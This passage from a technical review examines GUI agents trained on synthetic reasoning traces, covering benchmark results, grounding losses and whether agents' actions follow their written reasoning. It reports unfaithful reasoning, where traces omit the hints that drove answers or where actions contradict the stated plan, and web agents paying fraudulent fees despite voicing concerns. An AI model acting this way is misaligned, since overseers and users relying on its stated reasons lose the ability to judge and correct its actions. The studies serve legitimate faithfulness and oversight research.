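In both OpenCUA and GUI-Libra, agents trained on synthetic reasoning completed more tasks on live software than agents trained on actions alone. Some of the comparisons change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the reasoning. Long reasoning traces can also make an agent's clicks less accurate.

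### OpenCUA on OSWorld

OSWorld contains 369 tasks on a working desktop, each with a script that checks the result. Wang and colleagues used it for four comparisons:

| What differs | Training trajectories | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions alone, or the full recipe with traces | About 27,000 | 4.4% or 18.5% |
| Short traces, or reflective ones | 17,000 | 11.5% or 15.3% |
| Training on L2 only, or on a mixture of L1, L2 and L3 | About 28,000 | 13.1% or 18.5% |
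| Same agent tested with L1, L2 or L3 output | About 28,000 | 16.9%, 18.5% or 17.6% |

L1 consists of an action sentence and code, L2 adds a thought, and L3 also adds a description of the screen. The base model is Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Wang and colleagues do not name the base model for the 4.4 percent result, but it may also be Qwen2-VL-7B.

The first comparison has the largest gap but is the weakest evidence about reasoning, because the full recipe does more than add traces. It also changes how the agent receives earlier steps and mixes in general training data. In separate tests, showing the agent several recent screenshots instead of one raised its score substantially, and adding general text raised it slightly, so some of the 14-point gap comes from these other changes. Still, the recipe makes much better use of recordings. With 7,000 trajectories it reached 9.8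 percent, more than twice the score from 27,000 trajectories of bare actions.

The comparison of short and reflective traces uses the same model and recordings. The 3.8-point difference amounts to 14 tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reflective traces help the agent correct its own mistakes. The result favours these traces as a whole over AGUVIS-style thoughts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

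In the third comparison, both agents train for the same number of steps, and only the format of the text differs. Replacing some of the L2 examples with L1 and L3 examples raised the score by 5.4 points, or about 20 tasks. An agent can thus learn to act better from a mix of formats, even though it sees fewer examples in the format that works best in use.

In the last comparison, L2 completed only six more tasks than L1, a difference too small to be conclusive. If each task were an independent trial, the difference between two scores near 17 percent would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Testing on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the agent's results also vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues ran it 16 times without random sampling, from starting states that differed in little more than the system date. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent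 completed about 20 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 39 percent in at least one of the 16 attempts. In another set of runs, with slight randomness and a limit of 15 steps, it averaged 16.9 percent, the same as the L1 score.

At L1, where the agent acts without writing a thought, it still completed 16.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.4 percent for an agent trained on actions alone. Most of the improvement from the full recipe therefore remains without written reasoning.

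### How these scores compare with later ones

The scores above come from small models and the original version of OSWorld. Its maintainers have since repaired faulty tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues published these scores in October 2025, with a limit of 100 steps per task:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before OpenCUA training | 3.9% |
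| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before OpenCUA training | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 38.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 31.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |

All of these models are at least a year old by late 2026, so the table shows the state of the field in 2025. The ablations tested training data choices on a weak agent. Its score of 18.5 percent is less than a third of the best score in the table, and a stronger agent might benefit less from the same traces.

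The gains of the larger OpenCUA models over their base models also reflect much more than reasoning. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues used extra grounding data, general data, more human recordings and 8,000 trajectories from other agents. They also changed the reasoning traces, training the model first on rich reasoning and then on a shorter form that keeps the most useful information, especially reflection.

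Better grounding alone cannot explain the gains, because an agent must also work out which element it needs. Before OpenCUA training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was about as good at finding elements on ordinary screens as the OpenCUA agent built on Qwen2-VL-7B, and better on high-resolution professional software. Yet it completed 3.9 percent of tasks, while the smaller agent completed 23.0 percent.

### Direct action or reasoning?

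Wang and colleagues contrast their L2 result with AGUVIS and UI-TARS, where agents had done better acting directly than writing a thought first. But the UI-TARS results were mixed, so they conflict with the L2 result less than this contrast suggests. The UI-TARS developers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that could be prompted to answer either way. With one attempt per step, writing thoughts made the agent slightly worse on three benchmarks of recorded steps, all similar to its training data. Thoughts made it clearly better on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in live Android apps for which it had no matching training data.

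The UI-TARS paper attributes the losses to faulty reasoning, such as references to objects that aren't on the screen, which can lead the agent to the wrong action. When the agent sampled 16 or 64 outputs per step, it did better with thoughts than without them on the recorded steps too. More varied reasoning makes it more likely that one of the outputs contains the right action. But an agent in use has to pick one output without a label showing which is right.

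Models not fine-tuned on synthetic GUI traces show a similar split. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with their reasoning versions. Across four prompts for choosing recorded actions in AndroidControl, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 1 to 4.4 points. On AndroidWorld, it raised Claude's success rate by 4.3 to 9.5 points, depending on the set-up. The best result was 64.7 percent, up from 55.2. Gemini's accuracy on AndroidControl changed by less than 2 points in either direction, and its success rate on AndroidWorld fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points.

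A small net change in the number of tasks solved can hide many gains and losses. In the set-up where Claude did best, reasoning led it to solve 12 tasks it had failed without reasoning and to fail one it had solved. In the same set-up, Gemini gained about 12 tasks and lost about 14. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning has real benefits and harms that cancel out. Some of the changes may be due to chance, though, given how much OpenCUA's results varied between nearly identical runs.

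They also examined 67 AndroidControl cases that Claude got right without reasoning and wrong with it. In 48 percent, the action chosen after reasoning could also have advanced the task, but the benchmark accepted only the recorded one. Another 15 percent arose because the benchmark shows one fixed screen. Claude sometimes tried to go back and check an earlier setting, which would be sensible on a real phone. Together with unclear instructions, these faults in the benchmark account for about three quarters of the apparent errors.

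*Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2026) extended the comparison to six pairs of models, including small open ones. The gains from reasoning were still mostly marginal, and some set-ups performed worse with it. These studies measure the effect of reasoning when a model uses it, so they cannot show what an agent learns from an annotator model's traces.

Yang and colleagues test both. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on GUI-Libra's recordings with and without the traces, and then tested the agent trained with traces in both modes. Each score for recorded steps is the share matched in one attempt:

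| Training data | Output when tested | Recorded web steps | Recorded phone steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | Action only | 35.2% | 40.2% | 5.2% |
| Half with traces | Action only | 37.1% | 42.7% | 8.7% |
| Half with traces | Trace, then action | 32.0% | 44.5% | 13.0% |

This is a better test of traces than OpenCUA's 4.4 percent result, because the recordings and the base model stay the same. The "action only" output does include a short description of the action, so even the first agent learns some synthetic text. The AndroidWorld scores correspond to only about 6, 10 and 15 tasks. But after reinforcement learning, the three scores were in the same order and further apart, at 12.2, 18.3 and 25.2 percent.

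Writing a trace lowered the score by 5.1 points on the recorded web steps but raised it by 4.3 points on live phone tasks. The two benchmarks differ in platform as well as method, but UI-TARS and Claude also gained more from reasoning on live tasks.

### How a lower step score can go with more completed tasks

Yang and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain this. Let $M$ be the average probability that an agent gives to the recorded action, and $\bar\eta$ the average probability that it gives to other valid actions. The agent's probability $J$ of completing a task within $H$ steps then satisfies

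$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar\eta).$$

The term in brackets is the average probability of an invalid action on the recorded screens. $C$ measures how much more often some screens appear in the agent's runs than in the recordings. If the agent reaches screens that aren't in the recordings, $C$ has no finite value and the bound doesn't apply. The bound also assumes that a task fails only if at least one action is invalid. A benchmark of recorded steps measures only $M$, so it misses any improvement in $\bar\eta$.

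Suppose an agent trained without reasoning traces chooses the recorded action 60 percent of the time, another valid action 25 percent and an invalid one 15 percent. When it is trained with traces, the shares are 57, 35 and 8 percent. Its score for matching the recorded actions falls by 3 points. But suppose also that a task takes ten independent steps and any invalid action makes the task fail. The chance of completing it then rises from 20 percent ($0.85^{10}$) to 43 percent ($0.92^{10}$).

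The shares are invented, and a real agent can often recover from a wrong click. Recovery is another reason traces may help more on live tasks, where the agent has to notice, for example, that it opened the wrong menu two steps ago. In a recorded step, someone else has already kept the earlier actions on course. Testing only on recorded steps may therefore underestimate how much reasoning helps.

### Longer reasoning and worse clicks

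Training on synthetic reasoning improves planning but makes grounding worse. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on GUI-Libra's traces, then tested them on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark in which a model has to find the element that an instruction describes. They grouped the answers by length in 30-token ranges and measured accuracy in each group. Longer answers were less accurate, with especially large drops above 250 tokens. The same was true before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on long traces made very long answers more common.

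Length might not be the cause, since a model may write more when an element is hard to find. In another experiment, which partly resolves this doubt, Yang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model in three ways on the same data. Grounding improved modestly when the model learned to give only coordinates for a described target, fell slightly when it learned to give the action without a trace, and fell substantially when it learned to write the full trace first.

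Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in commercial models. When the models had to draw a box around the target on the phone screens of the original ScreenSpot, reasoning cut Gemini's accuracy from 50.2 to 21.5 percent and Claude's from 27.5 to 11.4 percent. But Claude improved from 6.4 to 15.0 percent when it had to give a single point. On AndroidControl, the models also received a list of elements with their positions, and grounding errors nearly disappeared. Reasoning therefore seems to interfere mainly with locating things in an image, and to matter less when the model can copy a position from text.

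An agent that can answer with or without a trace has the same parameters in both modes, but it clicks less accurately after writing a trace. So even if trace tokens dominate the training loss, that can't fully explain the lower accuracy. The trace itself must affect the click, perhaps because it mentions several other elements or because the coordinates come so long after the instruction.

Reasoning also takes time and money. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude wrote 3 to 15 times as many tokens when it reasoned. On ScreenSpot, where the answer is a single location, the average rose from 38 to 239 tokens.

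### Giving the click more weight

Yang and colleagues try to keep the planning benefit without losing accuracy. Their method, action-aware fine-tuning, includes every step in the training data twice, once with its trace and once without. It also uses their weighted loss with $\alpha_a = 2$ and $\alpha_g = 4$, so an action token counts twice as much as a trace token and a coordinate token four times as much.

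Each part's share of the loss depends on both its length and its weight. Suppose the trace has 210 tokens, the coordinates have 10 and the rest of the action has 30. The two changes then affect the shares as follows, averaged over the examples:

| Training | Trace | Rest of the action | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces throughout, equal weights | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Traces throughout, higher weights | 68% | 19% | 13% |
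| Half without traces, equal weights | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| Half without traces, higher weights | 34% | 40% | 26% |

With these lengths, leaving out half of the traces raises the coordinates' share about as much as weighting does, and doing both raises it more than sixfold. OpenCUA's mixture may have worked for a similar reason, since its L1 examples have no thought.

On ScreenSpot-v2, both changes improved accuracy:

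| Fine-tuning | 3B, action only | 3B, trace first | 7B, action only | 7B, trace first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces throughout, equal weights | Not tested | 73.4% | Not tested | 79.0% |
| Half without traces, equal weights | 79.4% | 73.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| Half without traces, higher weights | 81.0% | 76.2% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

Writing a trace still lowered the fully treated agents' accuracy by 4.8 points at 3 billion parameters and 3.4 points at 7 billion. Fine-tuning reduced the harm from long traces but did not remove it. The agents became about equally accurate with and without a trace only after reinforcement learning.

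On AndroidWorld, mixing in examples without traces helped more than weighting did. The 3-billion-parameter agent completed 5.2 percent of tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, 11.3 percent with the mixed data, and 13.0 percent with the mixed data and weighting. The last gain is only about two tasks, so it is weak evidence that weighting helps.

Longer training doesn't explain the gain from mixing, because the ordinary agent went through the traced data twice while the others went through the doubled data once. Seeing each action once with its trace and once without was better than seeing it twice with the trace. However, the ordinary agent scored higher on recorded phone steps, with 45.7 percent against 44.5 for the fully treated agent, so choosing on that benchmark alone would have meant picking the agent that completed fewer than half as many live tasks.

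Extra training in grounding, or locating elements on the screen, can make an agent worse at choosing its next action. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 grounding examples to the reinforcement learning stage, accuracy on two grounding benchmarks rose by 2 to 7 points, but most scores for choosing the next action fell.

### Useful traces need not be true

A higher success rate shows that the training made the agent's actions better. A trace can help with this even if it doesn't give the real reason for an action. It can name the target before the agent has to find it, or record which steps are finished. For example, Claude described clicking the Google search box as the most efficient next action. That claim was doubtful, but the trace still identified what to click.

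On AndroidWorld, roughly half of the gain from training on traces appears even when the agent gives only its action, without writing a trace. Training raised the success rate from 5.2 to 8.7 percent in that setting, and writing the trace raised it further to 13.0. After reinforcement learning, the two increases were 6.1 and 6.9 points. The gain without a written trace may come from what the model learned about apps and tasks while learning to reproduce the traces.

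The other half does depend on writing the trace, so the text affects what the agent does. But the success rate can't show which part of the text matters. The agent might rely on the name of the button and ignore the argument for pressing it.

Developers could test whether accurate traces improve performance by training two agents on the same steps, one with accurate traces and the other with traces of the same length and format that give false reasons for the same actions. None of the comparisons above does this. GUI-Libra's filtering comes closest, since it removed some mismatched traces and improved the agent, but it also removed the actions paired with those traces. Even if the agent trained on accurate traces did better, that would show only that accurate text is useful for training. The agent could still act for reasons it doesn't state.

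## Do the trained agents do what their reasoning says?

Trained agents usually do what their reasoning says, but not reliably. Studies of phone agents suggest that the action departs from the written reasoning in somewhere between 10% and 25% of steps. Even when the two agree, the agent may have chosen the action for other reasons. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes with it.

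### Comparing the reasoning with the correct action

Benchmarks of recorded steps usually score only the action. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, score the trace as well. At step $n$, let $c_n$ be the agent's trace, $a_n$ its action and $a_n^*$ the recorded action, which they treat as correct. They compute

$$\mathrm{EM}_n = \mathbf{1}\{a_n = a_n^*\}, \qquad \mathrm{GTA}_n = \mathbf{1}\{f(c_n) = a_n^*\}.$$

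EM stands for exact match and GTA for Ground-Truth Alignment. The function $f$ is an evaluator model that reads the trace and outputs the action it implies. Both scores use the same matching rule, which covers action type and parameters.

Each step then has one of four outcomes. Three of the examples below come from Dong and colleagues' tests of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The execution gap example comes from *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which found it in an agent built on the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

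| Outcome | GTA | EM | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | The trace refers to the option to add an item to the cart, and the click lands 50 pixels from the recorded one. |
| Execution gap | 1 | 0 | The trace plans a tap on the + button in Pinterest, but the agent outputs a command to launch an app. |
| Reasoning gap | 0 | 1 | The trace plans a click on the back button in the top left corner of a news app. The agent uses the phone's own back command, as in the recording. |
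| Both wrong | 0 | 0 | The task is to find a shop's best-rated table lamp. The trace plans to close a discount pop-up and the agent clicks to close it, but the recorded click is elsewhere. |

Averaging over all $N$ steps gives the rates of the two gaps:

$$\mathrm{EG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{GTA}_n = 1,\ \mathrm{EM}_n = 0\}, \qquad \mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{GTA}_n = 0,\ \mathrm{EM}_n = 1\}.$$

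The names can make a step sound worse than it is. Both ways of going back in the news app probably lead to the same page, so this reasoning gap is a small difference in method. The agent that closed a pop-up covering the products also acted sensibly, and it did exactly what its trace planned.

Dong and colleagues tested six models from the AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl families on AndroidControl, AITZ (Android in the Zoo) and CAGUI, which covers Chinese apps. Average GTA was higher than average EM in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Since GTA minus EM equals EG minus RG, the agents in those cases reasoned correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse. Execution gaps made up between 2.3 and 21.8 percent of steps, and reasoning gaps between 2.1 and 10.6 percent.

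Larger models also have this problem. Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and report that both gaps shrink with size, although the largest models still fail to carry out correct reasoning on more than 10 percent of steps. The trend is doubtful, because their detailed results put the execution gap of the 7-billion-parameter models at about 9.2 percent on the same benchmark, lower than that of the largest models. For GUI-Owl, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the execution gap on two datasets and increased it on AITZ.

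### How far to trust the evaluator

The evaluator is AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is also one of the six models under test. It receives the screenshot and the history along with the trace, because a phrase such as "click the confirm button below" is hard to turn into an action without the screen. But this also lets it supply an action that the trace doesn't imply. For example, if a trace contains only a plan to continue the search, the evaluator can use the screenshot to choose the sensible next click. If the agent clicks something else, the step counts as correct reasoning badly executed, even though the reasoning didn't specify a target.

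The evaluator's own skill is most likely to affect the results where it knows the apps well. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the evaluator, matches 91 percent of the recorded actions on CAGUI when it works as an agent, and the largest execution gaps among the other models occur on the same dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute these gaps to the other agents being unfamiliar with Chinese apps, but the evaluator's skill could explain part of them. AgentCPM-GUI-8B also has the smallest combined gap on AITZ and CAGUI, perhaps because a model that reads its own trace tends to choose the same action again.

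Dong and colleagues compared the evaluator's verdicts with human judgments. They sampled 1,800 steps, 200 for each of three agents on each dataset, and two annotators judged whether each trace implied the recorded action. They kept only the 1,431 steps on which both annotators gave the same clear verdict, so the comparison leaves out the most ambiguous traces. The evaluator agreed with the annotators on 77 to 94 percent of the steps they kept.

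Those errors are large compared with the gaps. A wrong GTA verdict always changes whether a step counts as a gap, since the step's EM score stays the same. If the evaluator is wrong on a share $e$ of steps, the measured total of the two gaps can therefore be off by as much as $e$ in either direction. Subtracting $e$ gives the smallest total that fits the data:

| Agent | Dataset | Measured EG + RG | Evaluator error | Smallest possible total |
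|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AITZ | 12.9% | 22.6% | 0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | CAGUI | 10.4% | 17.2% | 0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AndroidControl | 12.1% | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AITZ | 16.5% | 13.1% | 3.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CAGUI | 17.4% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl | 10.9% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AITZ | 15.4% | 16.0% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | CAGUI | 24.6% | 21.1% | 3.5% |
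| GUI-Owl-7B | AndroidControl | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which every evaluator error creates a false gap and none hides a real one. Each error rate also comes from fewer than 200 steps. Still, only GUI-Owl-7B on AndroidControl has a gap clearly larger than the evaluator's errors could produce.

GTA misses some mismatches between the trace and the action because it compares each with the recording but never with each other. If a trace plans to open the wrong menu and the agent scrolls instead, the step counts as "both wrong", the same as if the agent had opened that menu.

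### Comparing the reasoning with the agent's own action

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compare the trace with the action that the agent actually took. Three judge models each read a trace and choose an action 32 times. The most frequent choice of each judge counts as its vote, and the trace is consistent if the majority vote matches the agent's action. For 10,000 outputs of GUI-Owl-7B, the results were:

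| Trace and action | Action correct | Action wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
| Inconsistent | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

An agent is therefore much more likely to be wrong when its action doesn't match its reasoning. The mismatch may not cause the error, because a confusing screen could produce both.

The judges' mistakes may also exaggerate the contrast. Qu and colleagues tested the method on 648 hand-picked cases, half of them consistent. It wrongly flagged 15.7 percent of the consistent cases and caught 95.4 percent of the inconsistent ones. If these rates also held for the 10,000 outputs, the true share of mismatches $q$ would satisfy

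$$0.954\,q + 0.157\,(1 - q) = 0.249,$$

which gives 11.5 percent instead of the measured 24.9. More than half of the flagged outputs, about 1,390, would then be false alarms. If the actions in these false alarms were correct as often as other consistent actions, they would include about 1,000 correct ones, but the table has only 456 correct actions among all the flagged outputs. So either the method works better on ordinary outputs than on the test cases, or its false alarms fall mostly on wrong actions. The second explanation is plausible because the judges need the screen to place a click. Like Dong and colleagues' evaluator, they can fill in a vague trace with the right action, and an agent that acts wrongly then appears to contradict its own reasoning.

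Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the mismatches by hand. In 66, the agent used a different type of action from the one its trace called for. In 40, just over a third, it chose the wrong target, and in 2 the action was invalid. Some of the other mismatches may come from confusion about the action format. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, the agent plans a downward swipe but outputs an upward one. The two are easy to confuse because scrolling down a page takes an upward swipe.

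Cai and colleagues use fixed rules instead of a judge model. When they select training examples, the rules search the last four sentences of a trace for an explicit plan, such as a coordinate, a scroll direction or quoted text to type. The rules read only the text, so missing details can't be filled in from the screen. In a rule-based test on AndroidControl, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning acted consistently with its reasoning on 83.7 percent of the steps that the rules could judge. That figure excludes vague traces, but it supports the view that the mismatches are real and not just caused by lenient or inventive judge models.

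### Does the action depend on the reasoning?

The 7-Zip agent that clicks by habit would score well on all of these measures, because its sentence about the list matches its click. Some papers still call this agreement faithfulness. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, require a faithful agent to base its actions on the visible screen and to take the actions its reasoning commits it to. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, which people can judge by reading traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which they can establish only by changing a trace and observing what the agent does.

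Two tests on GUI agents come close to this. Qu and colleagues fed an agent's own trace back to it and sampled the action many times, with the trace held fixed. When the agent was free to write a new trace each time, its choices were more spread out than without reasoning. With the trace fixed, nearly all samples led to the same choice on most steps. For context $x$, trace $C$ and choice $A$, with $H$ for entropy, a measure of spread, the trace's influence is

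$$I(A; C \mid x) = H(A \mid x) - H(A \mid C, x).$$

If an agent ignored its trace, fixing the trace would leave the spread unchanged and the difference would be zero. Only the trace varies before the action, so a positive difference means that the trace affects the action. On a few steps the choice still varied with the trace fixed, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign of mismatch.

In Cai and colleagues' test, two versions of an agent continue from the same reasoning about Pinterest. One launches the app, while the other, which had been trained to carry out its plans, taps the + button. How much the reasoning determines the action therefore depends on the agent's training.

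Neither test changes the content of a trace, so neither shows which part of it matters. Experiments on text-only agents suggest that the conclusion can matter more than the facts before it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that may move a file only if it is unlocked. The researchers edited a finished trace to list a locked file as unlocked, but left the conclusion unchanged. Across more than 70 pairs of cases, this edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one. In one edited trace, the list showed alpha.log as unlocked, but the conclusion still named report.txt as the only unlocked file, and the agent acted on the conclusion.

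This doesn't prove that the facts were irrelevant, because they may have led the agent to its conclusion while it was writing. To test a reason, researchers would have to change it, delete everything after it, and let the agent rewrite the rest of the trace. For the 7-Zip step, they could replace "the list contains General Information" with "the list contains only License and Credits" and let the agent continue from there. An agent that uses its written observations should then look elsewhere or check the screen again, while one that clicks by habit would probably still choose the usual entry.

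Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran a related test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a small maze presented as text. They gave the model its position from one decision and the first part of its reasoning from another, where it had moved in a different direction. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally made after that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that position. They also tried adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always made the model switch when its confidence in its eventual move was below 70 percent, and did so in 62.5 percent of cases when its confidence was above 95 percent. Neutral sentences changed the choice in about 10 percent of cases overall.

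The reasoning text had a strong effect, but much of it came after the model had settled on a move. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. When the model stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. The text between those two points can read like deliberation, even though the outcome no longer changes.

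An agent that always follows its text isn't ideal either, since the text may be wrong. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a test in which researchers inserted a plausible but incorrect rationale before a household task in the text game ALFWorld. The original model followed it in 82 percent of cases, and a version trained to judge actions did so in 28 percent. A low rate can mean that the agent checks its reasoning against the situation or that it ignores the reasoning.

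### Agents that match their words without using them

The clearest evidence that consistency and dependence can come apart is from self-driving cars. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied models that take in camera images, write their reasoning and then output a path for the car. They edited the reasoning, left the images alone and measured how far the path moved. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

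$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}}).$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path after the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edited text, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the change from blanking the cameras. All rows use the same real driving events.

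| Model | Path ends on the stated side, left or right | Decision rewritten by a model | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA nearly always goes the way its text states, so it would score well on a consistency check. But negating the decision in the text hardly changes the car's path, which depends more on whether there is any text than on what the text means. Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to the meaning, but it is no better than chance at ending up on the stated side.

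The chance-level result may be partly due to the measure. Alpamayo-1.5 often describes small movements, such as a nudge to the right around a stopped truck, and a bend in the road could shift the end of the path further than the nudge does. The last column shows that deleting the reasoning had little more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model would have taken about the same path without the text. Editing the reasoning can change what an agent does even if the original text had no effect.

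Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried correcting the reasoning as the agent writes it. A second model predicted whether an unfinished trace would turn out wrong and steered the next words towards a better trace. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct traces rose from 76 to 90 percent, and collisions in a difficult set of simulated drives fell by 30 percent. For DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, correct statements about whether it was holding an object rose from 69 to 90 percent, but it completed about as many tasks as before. Screens differ from roads and robot arms, and a click on a named button is easier to match to a sentence than a path through traffic. Still, models with the same output format behaved so differently that each agent has to be tested to find out whether it does what its reasoning says.

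### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Editing a trace can't reveal a cause that the trace never mentions, so researchers also change the input and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and the open reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Similarly, moving the cursor in a screenshot would show whether a GUI agent had learned to click wherever the cursor is.

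In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.4 a screenshot and a list of page elements that contradicted each other, and recorded which one its stated belief followed. When the belief followed the list, the model clicked the wrong element in 65 percent of 66 cases. When the belief correctly followed the screenshot, the model still clicked the wrong element, as if it had believed the list, in 26 percent of 54 cases. The stated belief was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what the model would do.

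### Are synthetic traces to blame?

Synthetic traces can cause mismatches because, in some training examples, the reasoning names one button and the click lands on another. If 5 percent of examples had this fault and nothing on the screen indicated which ones, a model that imitated the data perfectly would depart from its reasoning on about 5 percent of sampled steps, and less often if it always took its most probable action. The true share of faulty examples is unknown, so nobody can say how much of an agent's mismatch comes from them.

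Dong and colleagues suspect that the long and sometimes inconsistent traces in AITZ teach agents to ignore the reasoning. They argue that an agent whose reasoning ability comes almost entirely from fine-tuning learns the actions and disregards the text. Consistent with this, the supervised version of UI-TARS-7B had a reasoning gap of 9.4 percent on AITZ and 2.5 percent on AndroidControl. However, the evaluator was also least accurate on AITZ for two of the three agents they checked, so evaluator error may explain part of the difference.

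A model's behavior can fail to match its reasoning even without training on synthetic GUI traces. In three of Okcu and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-20b correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway. The models whose reasoning omitted their use of hints were answering ordinary questions. Comparing existing GUI agents doesn't separate the causes, because the agents differ in base model, recordings and later training. One agent, UI-TARS, was trained both on thoughts written with the recorded action shown and on thoughts written with it withheld.

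A fair comparison would use one base model and one set of recorded steps, limited to those for which an annotator model that isn't shown the action can write a trace that matches it. Developers would train one copy of the base model on these traces and another on traces of similar length for the same steps, written by an annotator model that was shown the action. They could train more copies on traces in which a known share, say 5 or 20 percent, name the wrong target. They would then measure how often each copy's actions match its reasoning and how editing the reasoning changes its actions, and do the same for the base model, prompted to reason without any fine-tuning. If the base model is as inconsistent as the copies, the traces aren't the main cause. If only the copies trained on wrong targets get worse, the problem is errors in the data, not showing the annotator model the action. Developers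 should take all of these measurements before reinforcement learning, which can change how closely an agent's actions follow its reasoning.

### What a user can infer

Many agents ask for approval before a purchase or another step that is hard to undo, and the user may see the reasoning next to the request. Dong and colleagues warn that plausible reasoning can lead a user to over-trust the agent and authorise a harmful action. They infer this danger from the mismatches between reasoning and action and did not test it on users.

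Their warning applies most to a user who reads only the trace. A user who also sees the proposed action, ideally marked on the screen, can catch a click that contradicts the text. But in Qu and colleagues' results, 1,976 of GUI-Owl-7B's 4,013 wrong actions agreed with the reasoning, so a user who stopped only the mismatches would have missed about half of the errors.

Statements about earlier steps are harder to verify than statements about the current screen, which a user can check by looking at it. *MobiFlow* (2026) reports that some phone agents carried on as if an action had opened the next page when it had not. The statement "the delivery address is now set" in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the address was set, unless the address is visible.

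Agents that express doubt do not always act cautiously either. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on fraudulent sites. Agents that raised a concern about a payment still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 episodes, or 23 percent, compared with 3 of 360 when the concern was about passwords, card details or wallet access. Of the deceived agents that had raised a concern, 317 of 354 gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. On 105 tasks, agents built on different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

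An agent's stated reason matters most when a user relies on it for future decisions. For example, an agent may write that it picked a seller because the price was the lowest. The user can check that the price is the lowest and approve this purchase. But if the user then lets the agent buy without asking, assuming it compares prices, the stated reason has to be the real one. An agent that just clicks the first result would write the same sentence when that result was the cheapest, and perhaps even when it wasn't.

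## Can later training bring words and actions closer together?

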